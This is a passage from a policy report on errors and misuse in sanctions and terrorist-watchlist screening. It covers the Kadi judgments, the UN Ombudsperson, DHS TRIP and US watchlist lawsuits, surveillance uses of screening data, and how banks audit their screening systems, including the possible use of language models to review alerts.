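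Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and did not find that people deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern, but it took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, which may have made the participants more careful. If screening reviewers show the same stereotype effect, it would affect the same names that trigger the most false matches.

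In the American court cases, three people received a false alert in the course of their work. Ramirez's salesman refused the sale even though he had the conflicting birth dates in front of him. Fernandez's property manager did not read the alert. The manager who dealt with Cortez had never seen one before. He called his regional finance director, then searched OFAC's list himself, planning to compare birth dates if he found the name, according to *Sandra Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010). None of the three was a trained compliance reviewer, and cases that end in court are not typical. Still, only Cortez's manager tried to check the match, as every user of the product was supposed to do, and he had to work out the procedure himself.

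Reviewers' time probably matters as much as their training. Experts at TikTok Pay told He and colleagues that they needed about 12 minutes to review a case from scratch. At that pace, the 10,019 alerts at the example bank with a million customers would take about 2,000 hours. If a language model did the first review at the error rates in Huyut's test, between 40 and 1,250 innocent customers would remain, and their cases would take 8 to 250 hours to review. The bank could then carefully review every threatened refusal. However, the reviewers would read each case with the model's written reasons beside it, which is the condition under which the students and radiologists went wrong. With little extra work, a bank could ask reviewers to record their own comparison of names and dates before they see the model's.

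### Which errors reach someone who can fix them

| What went wrong | Who notices | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| False match, customer refused | The customer, who may not know the cause | The bank, then a data protection authority, a court or the British ombudsman |
| False match, payment delayed and then released | The customer, often without a reason | Nobody, since the bank has already cleared the alert |
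| Unjustified entry in a commercial database | The customer, once she has traced the source | The database company, then each bank |
| True alert wrongly cleared | Usually nobody | A second reviewer, if the file reaches one |
| No alert on a listed person | Usually nobody | The bank, if some other check exposes the person |

Only the person whom the bank stopped has a right of appeal, so nobody has a right to challenge an alert that the bank wrongly cleared, and the listed person will not complain. Article 76(5) requires human intervention in a decision to accept a customer as well as to refuse one. But if a model cleared the alert, the employee who approves the account may never see it, only that no alerts are outstanding, and the bank could argue that her approval still satisfies the rule.

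Article 77 requires banks to keep the documents from their customer checks, unredacted, for five years after the relationship ends or after a refusal. They must also keep a record of each assessment of suspicion, whether or not it led to a report. These files should contain the evidence of a wrong clearance, but the article does not require anyone to review them.

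## Contesting a listing made by a government

People who object to a government list make one of two complaints. Samira Haddad, the pharmacist in Antwerp, would say that she is not the person listed. Samira Hadad, who is on a list, might say that she should not be, because the accusation is false or because she left the armed group years ago.

The two complaints need different procedures because different people hold the evidence. Haddad, who was mistaken for Hadad, can settle hers with a passport, and the official who compares it with the entry need not reveal why Hadad was listed. Hadad, who disputes the listing itself, has to learn what the government thinks she did before she can answer, and she needs someone outside the agency that listed her to weigh her answer. American sanctions rules also treat the two complaints separately. One regulation lets people whose money a bank has blocked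 through mistaken identity ask OFAC to release it, and another lets listed people petition for removal.

Officials can mistakenly enter an innocent traveller's details in a suspected terrorist's record, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. If someone typed the birth date of a traveller named Haddad into the entry for a suspect named Hadad, every check of her passport would wrongly identify her as the suspect. She would have to get the entry corrected, which is hard if the government keeps the list secret.

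### Petitions to OFAC

A listed person petitions OFAC in writing. She can argue that OFAC never had a sufficient basis for the listing or that her circumstances have changed, and she can offer remedies, such as resigning from a company. OFAC usually replies with a questionnaire, which it aims to send within 90 days. The regulation sets no deadline for the decision, and OFAC publishes no regular figures on how many petitions it grants or how long they take. The 84 removals it announced in 2026 were part of a clean-up of old entries, so they do not show how petitioners fare.

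The agency that listed a person also decides her petition. If it refuses, she can sue, but American judges defer heavily to OFAC on sanctions and may read classified evidence that neither she nor her lawyer can see. In a 2012 case about Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that OFAC should have told the charity its reasons in time for it to answer them. The court said OFAC should also have tried to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence, for example by providing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The court still upheld the listing because it thought the evidence was strong enough that better procedure would not have changed the result.

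### The Kadi judgments

The United Nations put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its al-Qaida sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the list. Neither gave him the evidence. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him. Governments had argued that the Court could not review a Security Council decision, but it replied that it was reviewing the EU's own regulation, which had to respect fundamental rights whatever its origin. Kadi could not defend himself because he did not know the case against him, and the judges could not check that case either.

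The Court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the fault. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons supplied by the UN, considered his comments and listed him again. He sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him a second time. It set out what an authority must do:

- It must give the listed person the reasons, let him reply and examine the reply.
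- If he disputes the reasons, it must prove at least one that is serious enough to support the listing.
- If it withholds evidence on security grounds, the judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is not, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges ignore it. If it is, they consider how far his inability to answer weakens the evidence.

The EU had given the Court no evidence beyond the summary of reasons. One reason was too vague for Kadi to answer, and nothing supported the others. Kadi's victory was largely symbolic because the UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him.

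### The UN Ombudsperson

Kadi came off the UN list through the Office of the Ombudsperson, which the Security Council had created in December 2009, after the first judgment. The Ombudsperson receives petitions from people on the Islamic State and al-Qaida list, collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and recommends whether to keep the name. A recommendation to keep it is final. According to a notice from the Insurance Commission of The Bahamas, a recommendation to remove it takes effect after a fixed period unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee want to keep the name or the matter goes to the Security Council. According to the Ombudsperson's website in 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

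The procedure takes more than a year. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) gives the dates of one successful petition. The office sent it to the committee on 23 June 2023 and spent six months collecting information from governments. It submitted its report four months later, after dialogue with the petitioner. The committee heard the report on 21 June 2024 and decided on 23 August. The petitioner received formal notice on 6 September, more than 14 months after the start. A refused petition from the same period took almost 14 months.

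By 28 March 2025, the committee had decided 105 petitions that went through the whole procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The 69% success rate suggests that many listings were weak, but it cannot be generalized to listed people who never petitioned. The Ombudsperson thinks that many listed people do not know about the office. A removal also does not prove that the original listing was wrong, because the Ombudsperson considers only whether the information he has gathered justifies the listing today.

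Some removals may also be mistaken, because the Ombudsperson depends on governments to defend their listings. In the two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven governments did not reply to him. He has 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, and a government without one may withhold evidence that would have justified the listing.

Since June 2024 petitioners have received the Ombudsperson's full report, with deletions only for security, instead of a summary. In other respects the office has become weaker. A shortage of UN money prevented the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, from interviewing one petitioner on time, and the committee had to extend the case by two months. He resigned in March 2025, with effect from 1 October, having complained in earlier reports that the office lacked institutional independence. His mandate never covered the other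 UN sanctions lists. People on those lists apply to the UN Focal Point for De-listing, a secretariat office described in its *2023 informal report of the Focal Point for De-listing*. The 2006 resolution that created the office gave it no power to recommend an outcome.

### What American travellers can find out

Unlike the sanctions lists, the US terrorist watchlist is secret. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, accepts a name if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism. The watchlist also includes people called exceptions, who do not meet that standard but have some connection to suspected terrorists. The no-fly list is a small subset of the watchlist with stricter criteria.

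Travellers use the same form to complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP) whether they have been mistaken for a listed person or wrongly listed themselves. If officials find that they have confused an applicant with a listed person, they add her to a list of cleared travellers and give her a seven-digit number to enter when she books flights. Officials usually do not tell an applicant whether she was ever on the watchlist, and may write only that they have made any necessary changes to her records. But Americans barred from flying can ask for confirmation that they are on the no-fly list and, where possible, for the reasons. They can then send evidence and appeal to the head of the Transportation Security Administration.

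GAO counted roughly 20,000 applications from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Most came from people whose trouble had nothing to do with the watchlist, such as random searches. The remaining 289 ended as follows:

| Outcome | Applicants |
|---|---|
| On the watchlist, no change | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 |
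| Never on it, confused with someone who was | 21 |

Only 21 of these people had Haddad's problem. The other 268 were on the list, and the review removed or downgraded 97 of them, more than a third. Some of the 88 people it removed may have belonged on the list at first and changed their behavior later. But the Threat Screening Center is supposed to review its entries on Americans twice a year, and these entries remained until the people complained.

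The procedure for the no-fly list produced fewer results. Nine people asked for reasons in that period. The government moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person took an appeal to the last stage and stayed on the no-fly list.

### What official reviews found

The Justice Department's inspector general, who has access to the files, published the best evidence on the entries themselves, but it is old. In 2007 the inspector general's auditors tested 105 watchlist records that had already passed the screening centre's quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. A second audit, in 2009, found that in 15% of the 216 terrorism investigations sampled, FBI agents had not nominated suspects for the watchlist when they should have. In 8% of closed cases they had not removed the person from it, and in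 72% they had removed the person late. Nobody has published comparable figures since.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the watchlist on 23 January 2025. According to *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, a commentary on the legal website Just Security, the Board counted more than a million people on the list, about 6,000 of them Americans, and recommended changes to improve the list's integrity. The commentary calls for more far-reaching reform.

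The Board has had little capacity to follow up. President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. It still had only one in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, including that they set overall time limits for answering complaints, since none existed. By August the agencies had carried out one of them. A bill introduced that month, H.R. 4971, would require Homeland Security to check each of its new nominations for errors and audit its nominations of Americans every year, according to its text on BillSponsor.

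### Three lawsuits over the American watchlist

In *Latif v. Holder*, 13 citizens and permanent residents whom airlines had refused to carry sued because DHS TRIP would not tell them whether they were on the no-fly list. A federal judge in Oregon ruled for them in 2014, finding that the ban on flying seriously restricted their freedom and that the risk of error was high because the standard for listing was low and officials saw only one side of the evidence. The government then told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list, and in 2015 it introduced the procedure for confirming no-fly status and giving reasons. In 2019 an appeals court accepted the new procedure for the remaining plaintiffs, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence from them.

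*Elhady v. Kable* concerned the wider watchlist. Twenty-three American citizens described long detentions and repeated searches at borders and airports, and in 2019 a federal judge in Virginia ruled the redress procedure inadequate. The Fourth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021. It held that delays and searches do not take away the freedom to travel, and that a secret listing does not damage a reputation in the way the law requires. Because the plaintiffs had lost nothing the Constitution protects, the government owed them no particular procedure, and the court did not have to consider how often the list was wrong.

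Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan in 2009. According to his complaint, summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), two FBI agents at the American embassy told him he could not fly home because he was on the no-fly list. He alleged that they offered to take him off it if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide. It promised not to list him again based on "currently available information".

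All nine justices ruled that the government's promise was not enough to end Fikre's case. *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) explains that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to recur. Otherwise, the defendant could stop, have the case dismissed and start again. The promise did not cover what the government might do if Fikre did the same things in future. The ruling only let the case continue, 11 years after it began.

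The government may often remove people from the watchlist while they are suing over their listing. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that supported Fikre, identified 40 citizens and residents who had challenged their listings in court, and argued that the government repeatedly removed people when doing so would end their cases. These removals may have an innocent explanation, since a lawsuit can prompt a review that finds the entry unjustified. GAO found that when someone who has already applied to DHS TRIP sues, the Threat Screening Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information that might affect the listing. Either way, the plaintiff never learns why he was listed, and no court rules on the reasons.

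### The case for secrecy

The government's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the terrorist watchlist. It argues that confirmation could reveal an investigation's sources and methods, and that suspects who know they are being investigated can change their behaviour, avoid detection and destroy evidence. The argument is strongest for the lower levels of the list. A suspect who is only searched more often cannot be sure why, and confirmation from DHS TRIP would tell him. The argument is weak for people whom an airline has turned away on the government's orders, since they already have good reason to suspect that they are listed.

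Courts have found several ways to limit the effects of keeping the reasons for a listing secret. They can provide a summary that leaves out the secrets, let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence, or have a judge read the file alone. These methods protect the sources but limit the listed person's ability to answer the evidence. A judge can notice that a report is vague or contradicts itself, but usually only the listed person can point out that he was in another country on the day in question. The Kadi judgment therefore requires judges to consider how much weight secret evidence deserves when nobody could answer it.

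In Fikre's case, the government warned that letting such suits proceed could force it to disclose classified information. The Court rejected the argument, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. Two justices added in a separate opinion that the ruling did not require the government to disclose such information to Fikre or to a court, so the dispute over disclosure will return if the case reaches the evidence stage.

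### The Mathews test

American courts usually decide how much procedure the government owes someone by applying the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about ending a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing. They weigh the person's interest against the government's, which includes the cost of additional safeguards. They also consider the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take the person's interest away, and how much the additional safeguards would probably help. The test binds the government but not private banks, and foreigners abroad without ties to the United States generally cannot rely on it.

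Suppose Haddad has moved to Chicago as a permanent resident. The government uses the example bank's software to screen a million air passengers, 20 of whom are on the no-fly list, and gets the same 19 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. If an official searches her bag and lets her go, she has no claim under the reasoning in *Elhady*, but if the official bars her from flying, she has one under the reasoning in *Latif*.

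The risk of error is the share of false alerts that reviewers wrongly confirm. Suppose also that every barred passenger asks for a hearing, and that each hearing costs $1,000. Suppose the hearings correct nine out of ten wrongful bans but mistakenly lift the bans on 5% of the passengers who really are listed, or about one person.

| False alerts wrongly confirmed | Innocent people barred | Hearings | Bans corrected | Cost per correction | Listed people freed |
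|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.9 | $22,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 29 | 9 | $3,200 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 119 | 90 | $1,300 | 1 |

In the first row, the hearings free about as many listed people as innocent ones, so the government has a good argument against the hearings. In the last row, they free 90 innocent people for each listed one. The rows differ only in the rate of wrong confirmations, which the US government does not publish. GAO left the number of Americans on the watchlist out of its public report because agencies consider it sensitive.

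Partial figures do not settle the matter, because each side can choose its denominator. In *Mathews*, reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the benefit decisions that people appealed to a hearing but only 3.3% of all decisions, and the Court was wary of relying on either number. Similarly, the 88 removals from the watchlist are 30% of the 289 applicants connected to it, but about 1.5% of the roughly 6,000 Americans on it. Neither figure is an error rate, since nobody has checked the entries of people who did not apply. Without an error rate, judges estimate the risk from the design of the procedure, as the judge in *Latif* did.

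Cheaper machine review lowers the cost of safeguards, which under the test is a reason to require more of them. Giving a $1,000 hearing to all 10,000 falsely flagged passengers would cost $10 million, but having a language model check each alert again at $2 would cost $20,000. Machine review may also lower the risk of error before any hearing, which is a reason to require fewer safeguards. If models cut wrong confirmations from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the cost of correcting a wrongful ban rises from $3,200 to $22,000, and the government can argue that hearings are no longer worth holding.

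The second argument has some force against Haddad's complaint if the government publishes the error rate it relies on. It has almost none against Hadad's, because better matching cannot fix an unjustified entry, and even a model that reads the whole file has only the information officials put there. Hadad's problem was also more common among the applicants GAO counted, with 88 removals and 21 mistaken identities. The money that matching saves could pay for more frequent checks of old entries and for unclassified summaries, which would give Hadad something to answer. A model could draft the summaries and an official could clear them for release.

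## How screening can be turned into surveillance

Screening can harm people even when the software matches them correctly and the list entry is accurate. Misuse means using a watchlist, a look-up or identity data for a purpose that the screening law does not allow. If Samira Haddad's bank used the nationality and address from its customer checks to decide which insurance to sell her, it would break the law. Article 76 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation allows banks to process such data only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. It forbids any later use that is incompatible with those purposes and bans all commercial use.

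A birth date in a customer's file can prove that a match is false, but the file doesn't show why somebody opened it. Misuse is proven only when a court, or the body responsible for the list or the rules, finds that someone broke the rules. Many reported cases have no such finding. In some, nobody has yet tested the allegations, and in others officials openly rely on a legal power whose scope critics dispute.

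| Route to misuse | What it could look like at a bank | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Adding critics, journalists or their relatives to a list | A manager puts a hostile journalist on the bank's internal list | A new entry with a date, an author and a source |
| Looking up people who are not customers | An employee screens a neighbour who never applied for an account | A search with no application or account attached |
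| Passing identity data to other agencies | The bank sends the immigration police the details of all customers of one nationality | A request or agreement, and a file transfer at both ends |
| Changing thresholds or model instructions so that the system flags one group | An engineer lowers the threshold for Arabic names only | A changed setting, and a jump in that group's alerts |

### Putting critics on a list

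Interpol, the police organisation of 196 countries, circulates red notices. These ask police forces to find and arrest someone a member country wants to put on trial or imprison. Interpol's constitution forbids involvement in political matters, but a government can accuse an opponent of an ordinary crime. A British parliamentary committee heard that China, Russia and Turkey abuse the notices most, according to EIN, an immigration law information service.

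The accusation can reach a bank even if no police officer acts on it. Bromund (2025) explains in *How the Abuse of Interpol Contributes to Transnational Repression* that the companies that sell customer-check data to major banks see Interpol's public notices. Banks then often close the person's account, because keeping it open risks American penalties. A government can sometimes get the same result just by announcing that it has requested a notice.

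Bromund describes these closures as uncommon. Interpol publishes only a minority of notices, which he puts at about 15%. The French outlet Disclose put the public share below 10% of 86,000 active notices, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026).

The best evidence of misuse comes from Interpol's own appeal body, the Commission for the Control of Files, which removed at least 322 notices in 2024 as unjustified. The true number of abusive notices could be much higher, because people can't contest a notice until they discover it. The International Bar Association (2024) reports that innocent people usually find out at a border, when they are refused a visa, or when a bank freezes or closes their accounts. The commission hears no testimony, and applicants sometimes wait years.

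Igor Pestrikov fled Russia with his family after refusing in 2022 to supply metal products to buyers chosen by the government. Russia then sought his arrest through a diffusion, a request that one country sends directly to others through Interpol. For the two years the request was active, he could not rent a flat and banks froze his accounts. The commission that reviews Interpol's files deleted it after he argued that the case against him was political. It is unclear how his banks learned of the request, so his case is good evidence of the harm but weaker evidence that a commercial database spread the accusation. Interpol told the BBC, which reported his story, that some of the accusations against Interpol misunderstood its system or contained factual errors.

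### Looking up people who are not customers

On 31 December 2024 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office sent every bank in the country a letter marked "strictly confidential", asking for data on the personal accounts of three activists. In January it sent letters about two more. The dates come from a complaint by Civic Initiatives, a Serbian organisation whose director was one of the five. Because the office wrote to all the banks, even those where the activists had no account had to search for them.

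The office told Al Jazeera that it had acted for another state body, which suspected several crimes, but it would not name the body or the crimes. The Conference of INGOs of the Council of Europe (2025), which represents non-governmental organisations, replied that a vague reference to crime does not justify obtaining someone's bank records. No court has decided who is right, so the misuse is still an allegation.

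An earlier Serbian case is better established. In July 2020 news broke that the same office had sought bank data on 20 people and 37 organisations, including investigative journalists. An official described this as "regular activities" to assess the risk of terrorist financing, according to Euronews (2020). ECNL's *Serbia misuses anti-terrorism laws to curb work of NGOs* (2020) reports that United Nations human rights experts objected that November. In April 2021 MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that assesses Serbia's anti-money-laundering system, said that such an office may not request information without a clear suspicion, and cautioned Serbia against using the rules to target civil society.

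Civic Initiatives adds that pro-government media used the data for propaganda. In 2024 a pro-government television channel broadcast the financial transactions, including salaries, of 39 organisations and 11 donors. The complaint does not establish who supplied this information.

Governments can cite the FATF's standards to justify such requests, and the FATF has accepted that countries misapply them. According to its *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*, the FATF began a review in 2021 that covered the suppression of non-profit organisations, and in 2023 it rewrote its recommendation on them because some countries had imposed disproportionate measures. In June 2025 it adopted a procedure for handling misuse of its standards. When the accused country is a FATF member, another member must start the procedure together with a second party, such as the World Bank (Global NPO Coalition on FATF,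 2025), so a charity whose bank records the government has seized cannot start it alone.

### Passing identity data to another agency

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collects airline passengers' names and birth dates for security checks. Since May 2025 it has also shared them with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports foreigners. The watchdog group American Oversight obtained the data-sharing agreement through a lawsuit and published it in July 2026, according to Government Executive's *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (2026). In January 2026, TSA's acting head told Congress, "We don't send the information to ICE, we help ICE check against information."

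By April 2026, TSA had shared the details of more than 31,000 travellers with ICE, leading to more than 800 arrests, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites Reuters (Ramirez, Tlaib and colleagues, 2026). That is about one arrest for every 39 travellers. The members ask whether ICE requests data on particular people or receives it in bulk, and whether the data include US citizens.

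The documents prove that the sharing took place, but its legality is disputed. TSA relies on its 2008 rule on using passenger data for aviation safety. A Homeland Security spokeswoman defended the policy by saying people in the country illegally should fly only to "self-deport home", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A European bank would struggle to justify a similar transfer of customer data under Article 76, because finding people who have overstayed a visa serves neither of the permitted purposes.

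### Changing who gets flagged

Nobody appears to have proved that an organisation secretly changed a threshold or a model's instructions to flag one group. The closest documented cases come from American immigration enforcement in 2025, where officials chose the criteria themselves.

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began comparing the records of 1.3 million foreign students with an FBI database of contacts with the police. The search produced about 16,000 matches, and officials discarded some 9,600 of them as false, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. The State Department then revoked about 3,000 visas. The database also includes dismissed charges, crime victims and missing persons. One student who sued had only a speeding ticket, which he had declared on his visa application.

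A bad criterion harmed many of these students, even though the software had identified them correctly. When a judge asked Andre Watson, the official responsible, whether the initiative was in writing anywhere, he answered "No, ma'am" (U.S. District Court hearing transcript, 2025). The government restored the students' records in April, after judges had ruled against it in dozens of cases, according to Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025).

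Officials selected other students and academics for their opinions. ICE formed a team to work through 5,000 names on Canary Mission, a private website that profiles people it considers anti-Israel, and the team wrote about 200 reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the academics who sued, summarises the trial testimony, in which Watson said he had passed every report he received under the programme to the State Department. A memo at the department recommended deporting the student Rümeysa Öztürk, although it noted that ICE had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for terrorism.

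On 30 September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also criticised the government's heavy reliance on Canary Mission, according to The Intercept (2025). In August 2026 a second judge held that policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). These rulings are the strongest findings against any of the American programmes, but they are not final. The first case was still on appeal in October 2026, the date of the brief in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026).

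AI's role is less clear. EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), a case summary by a digital rights group, alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to monitor what foreigners lawfully in the country say online. On 1 October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to EFF (2026), but he has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. The State Department has revoked more than 175,000 visas since January 2025 and attributes most of the revocations to criminal activity, according to Greene's *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (2026). That total does not show how officials identified the visa holders or how many they selected with AI.

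### What AI adds

The first change is that AI reduces the staff time needed. Between 10 and 20 employees with spreadsheets ran the 1.3 million students' names, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. They could do this because the database returned short police records. Reading what each student had published would take far longer. At the 12 minutes per case that TikTok Pay's experts needed, a team of 20 would take more than seven years (260,000 hours). At the 0.41 minutes per case that ARIA, the company's AI system, needed, 100 copies of a model could finish in under four days. These figures are only a rough guide, because TikTok Pay was reviewing alerts, which is a different task. But staff time did limit screening in 2025. An ICE official testified that a normal group of analysts "couldn't handle that workload" for the 5,000 names on Canary Mission.

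AI also makes it easier to extend a search to relatives and associates. Databases of politically exposed persons already record some of these links, and a language model could extract many more from wedding announcements, obituaries and photo captions. If it found ten people connected to each of 5,000 critics, the search would reach up to 50,000 people, most of whom may never have criticised anyone. Some would be included by mistake, because a model may attribute another Samira Haddad's posts to the pharmacist in Antwerp, who would have no list entry to contest.

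Finally, one written instruction can change every decision a model makes. Governments have always issued instructions, and AAUP's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025) lists several State Department cables on revoking visas, including one called "Catch and Revoke". But a cable goes to many officials, and any of them can object, leak it or testify about it. The person who changed a model's instructions may be the only one who has read them. Human staff are an unreliable safeguard, since Watson never declined to refer a case, but he and his colleagues could at least answer questions in court.

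A change aimed at one group may affect a bank's totals only slightly. Suppose the example bank with a million customers has 50,000 with Arabic names, and 1% of innocent customers trigger an alert. If someone lowers the threshold from 85 to 80 for Arabic names only, and the rate for that group rises to 4%, the group's false alerts rise from 500 to 2,000. The bank's total rises from about 10,000 to 11,500, which a manager could easily attribute to new names on a list.

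### Whether logs make misuse easier to trace

Automation can also leave better evidence than manual work. For every decision, software can store the customer's record, the list version, the threshold, the model, its exact instructions and its answer. If the student initiative had run on such a system, the judge could have read the criteria instead of asking an official to remember them. An investigator could also rerun the old decisions with the earlier instructions and count the people the change affected, which is impossible when 20 employees each interpreted a spoken order in their own way.

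Logs can expose misuse only if they are complete and the people who misuse the system cannot edit them. An official who can rewrite a model's instructions may also be able to switch off the record of the change. Even a complete log may not reveal why an instruction was written. An instruction to pass on anyone who has "recently travelled to Lebanon" may look like an ordinary risk rule, and the log would not show that its author wanted to find a particular journalist's sources.

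Written records existed in several of these cases, but outsiders had trouble getting them. The TSA agreement was not public for 14 months, until a lawsuit forced its release. ICE's reports on the students came out on the morning of the trial. The visa lawsuits began because the government had revoked a visa or arrested someone, which gave people a reason to ask for the files. If a model scans a person's posts and flags nothing, that person has no reason to ask, even though the log records the search.

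## Audits that measure errors and detect misuse

Auditors examine a screening system either to measure how often it errs or to find out whether someone has used it for an unlawful purpose. Most current rules deal with errors, with more emphasis on missed matches than on false ones. Detecting misuse requires different methods, because a misused system may be making no mistakes.

### What the current rules check

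Part 504 of New York's financial regulations requires banks to maintain a "filtering program" that stops transactions OFAC prohibits. According to the text on Justia, a bank must test the program from end to end, before and after it goes into use. The tests cover the incoming data, the matching logic, the results, and whether the threshold suits the bank's risks. If the bank finds a serious weakness, it must record what it is doing about it, and the state's supervisor can inspect the record. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the proposed rule also covered databases of politically exposed persons (PEPs) and banks' internal lists, but the final one covers only OFAC's lists.

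The Wolfsberg Group's voluntary guidance recommends independent tests of whether the software raises the alerts it should, and whether the rules that suppress unwanted alerts fit the risk the bank is willing to take. The testers can come from internal audit, a separate group within the compliance department or an outside firm. At a minimum, they report their findings to the team responsible for sanctions, which decides whether to fix a fault or accept the risk.

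The FCA, Britain's financial supervisor, tests firms' screening systems itself. According to its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), it tested them with names from the UK sanctions list, some exactly as listed and some with small changes, such as a minor spelling variation. It reports success rates of 90% for the exact names and 75% for the altered ones. Some systems gave a listed person a score below the threshold because the name included a title. Others left out one-word names and names containing digits, or failed without an alert when a name was too long for the field. In several cases the firm had to ask its vendor to explain the failure.

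The two percentages may overstate how well the firms did. The FCA describes them as the share of "alerts raised during testing" that identified the right party. If names that raised no alert were left out of the calculation, the firms found fewer than 90% of the exact names.

The consultation draft of *Article 30 Screening requirements* (2026), from the European Union's new authority, AMLA, sets out what banks must screen and when, but does not require them to test the software. Banks would screen all of a customer's names, in the original script or transliterated, and any aliases. They would do this when the customer joins, when a sanctions list changes, and when the customer's own details change significantly. They would compare each match with everything they know about the customer and consult other sources if in doubt. AMLA published the final standards on 30 September 2026, in *Draft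 Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), and the next step is adoption by the European Commission.

Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, cover calibration. AML Analytics (2026), a company that sells screening tests, quotes them as requiring settings sensitive enough to catch listed people but not so sensitive that they cause many false matches. The company says a bank must also show that people independent of both the vendor and the operational teams have reviewed its tuning decisions.

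| Source | What it checks | How it treats false matches |
|---|---|---|
| New York Part 504 | Data, matching logic, thresholds and results for OFAC's lists | Does not mention them |
| Wolfsberg Group | Expected alerts, suppression rules, complete data | As unnecessary work for reviewers |
| FCA tests | Whether systems find exact and altered names from the UK list | Reports no test of them |
| European Banking Authority | Sensitivity of the matching | As an error to avoid, alongside missed matches |
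| AMLA's draft article | What to screen, when, and how to check a match | Requires a check that the customer is the intended target |

Supervisors look mainly for missed matches, and their penalties reflect this focus. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions* reports that the FCA, in its case against the British bank Starling, objected that the bank had not screened all its cross-border payments against the full sanctions list. The European Banking Authority's guidelines are the clearest exception.

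When the other documents discuss false matches, they usually treat them as a cost to the bank. Guidance from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka (2024), gives the example of an institution that stops screening against weak aliases because the extra false matches make its system less efficient. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that managers count alerts by list, jurisdiction and business line, but does not suggest counting them by customers' nationality or type of name. A bank could follow all this advice and still stop Samira Haddad, the pharmacist in Antwerp, every time she applied for something.

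### Why rereading cleared alerts finds so little

An auditor might start by rechecking a random sample of cleared alerts. Suppose a language model does the first review at the example bank, which has 19 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. The model clears 9,200 of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones, so it misses 0.4 listed people on average. A sample of 1,000 cleared alerts would contain 0.04 listed people on average, so the auditor would have to repeat the audit about 24 times, on new alerts each time, to find one.

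A sample with no errors is also weak evidence. Even if the model had wrongly cleared all 19 true alerts, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one-in-nine chance of containing none of them.

Testing around the threshold has the same problem. Projective Group's *the art of tuning sanctions screening*, a consultancy's guide, recommends checking matches that score just above and just below the threshold. At the example bank, lowering the threshold from 85 to 80 adds 30,000 false alerts and one true alert. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these pairs would have about a 3% chance of seeing the listed person.

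Most firms cannot learn their detection rate from real cases. According to the FCA, 95% of the British firms that reported automated or repeat screening had found no true matches among their customers since 2022. These firms may have had no listed customers or may have missed them.

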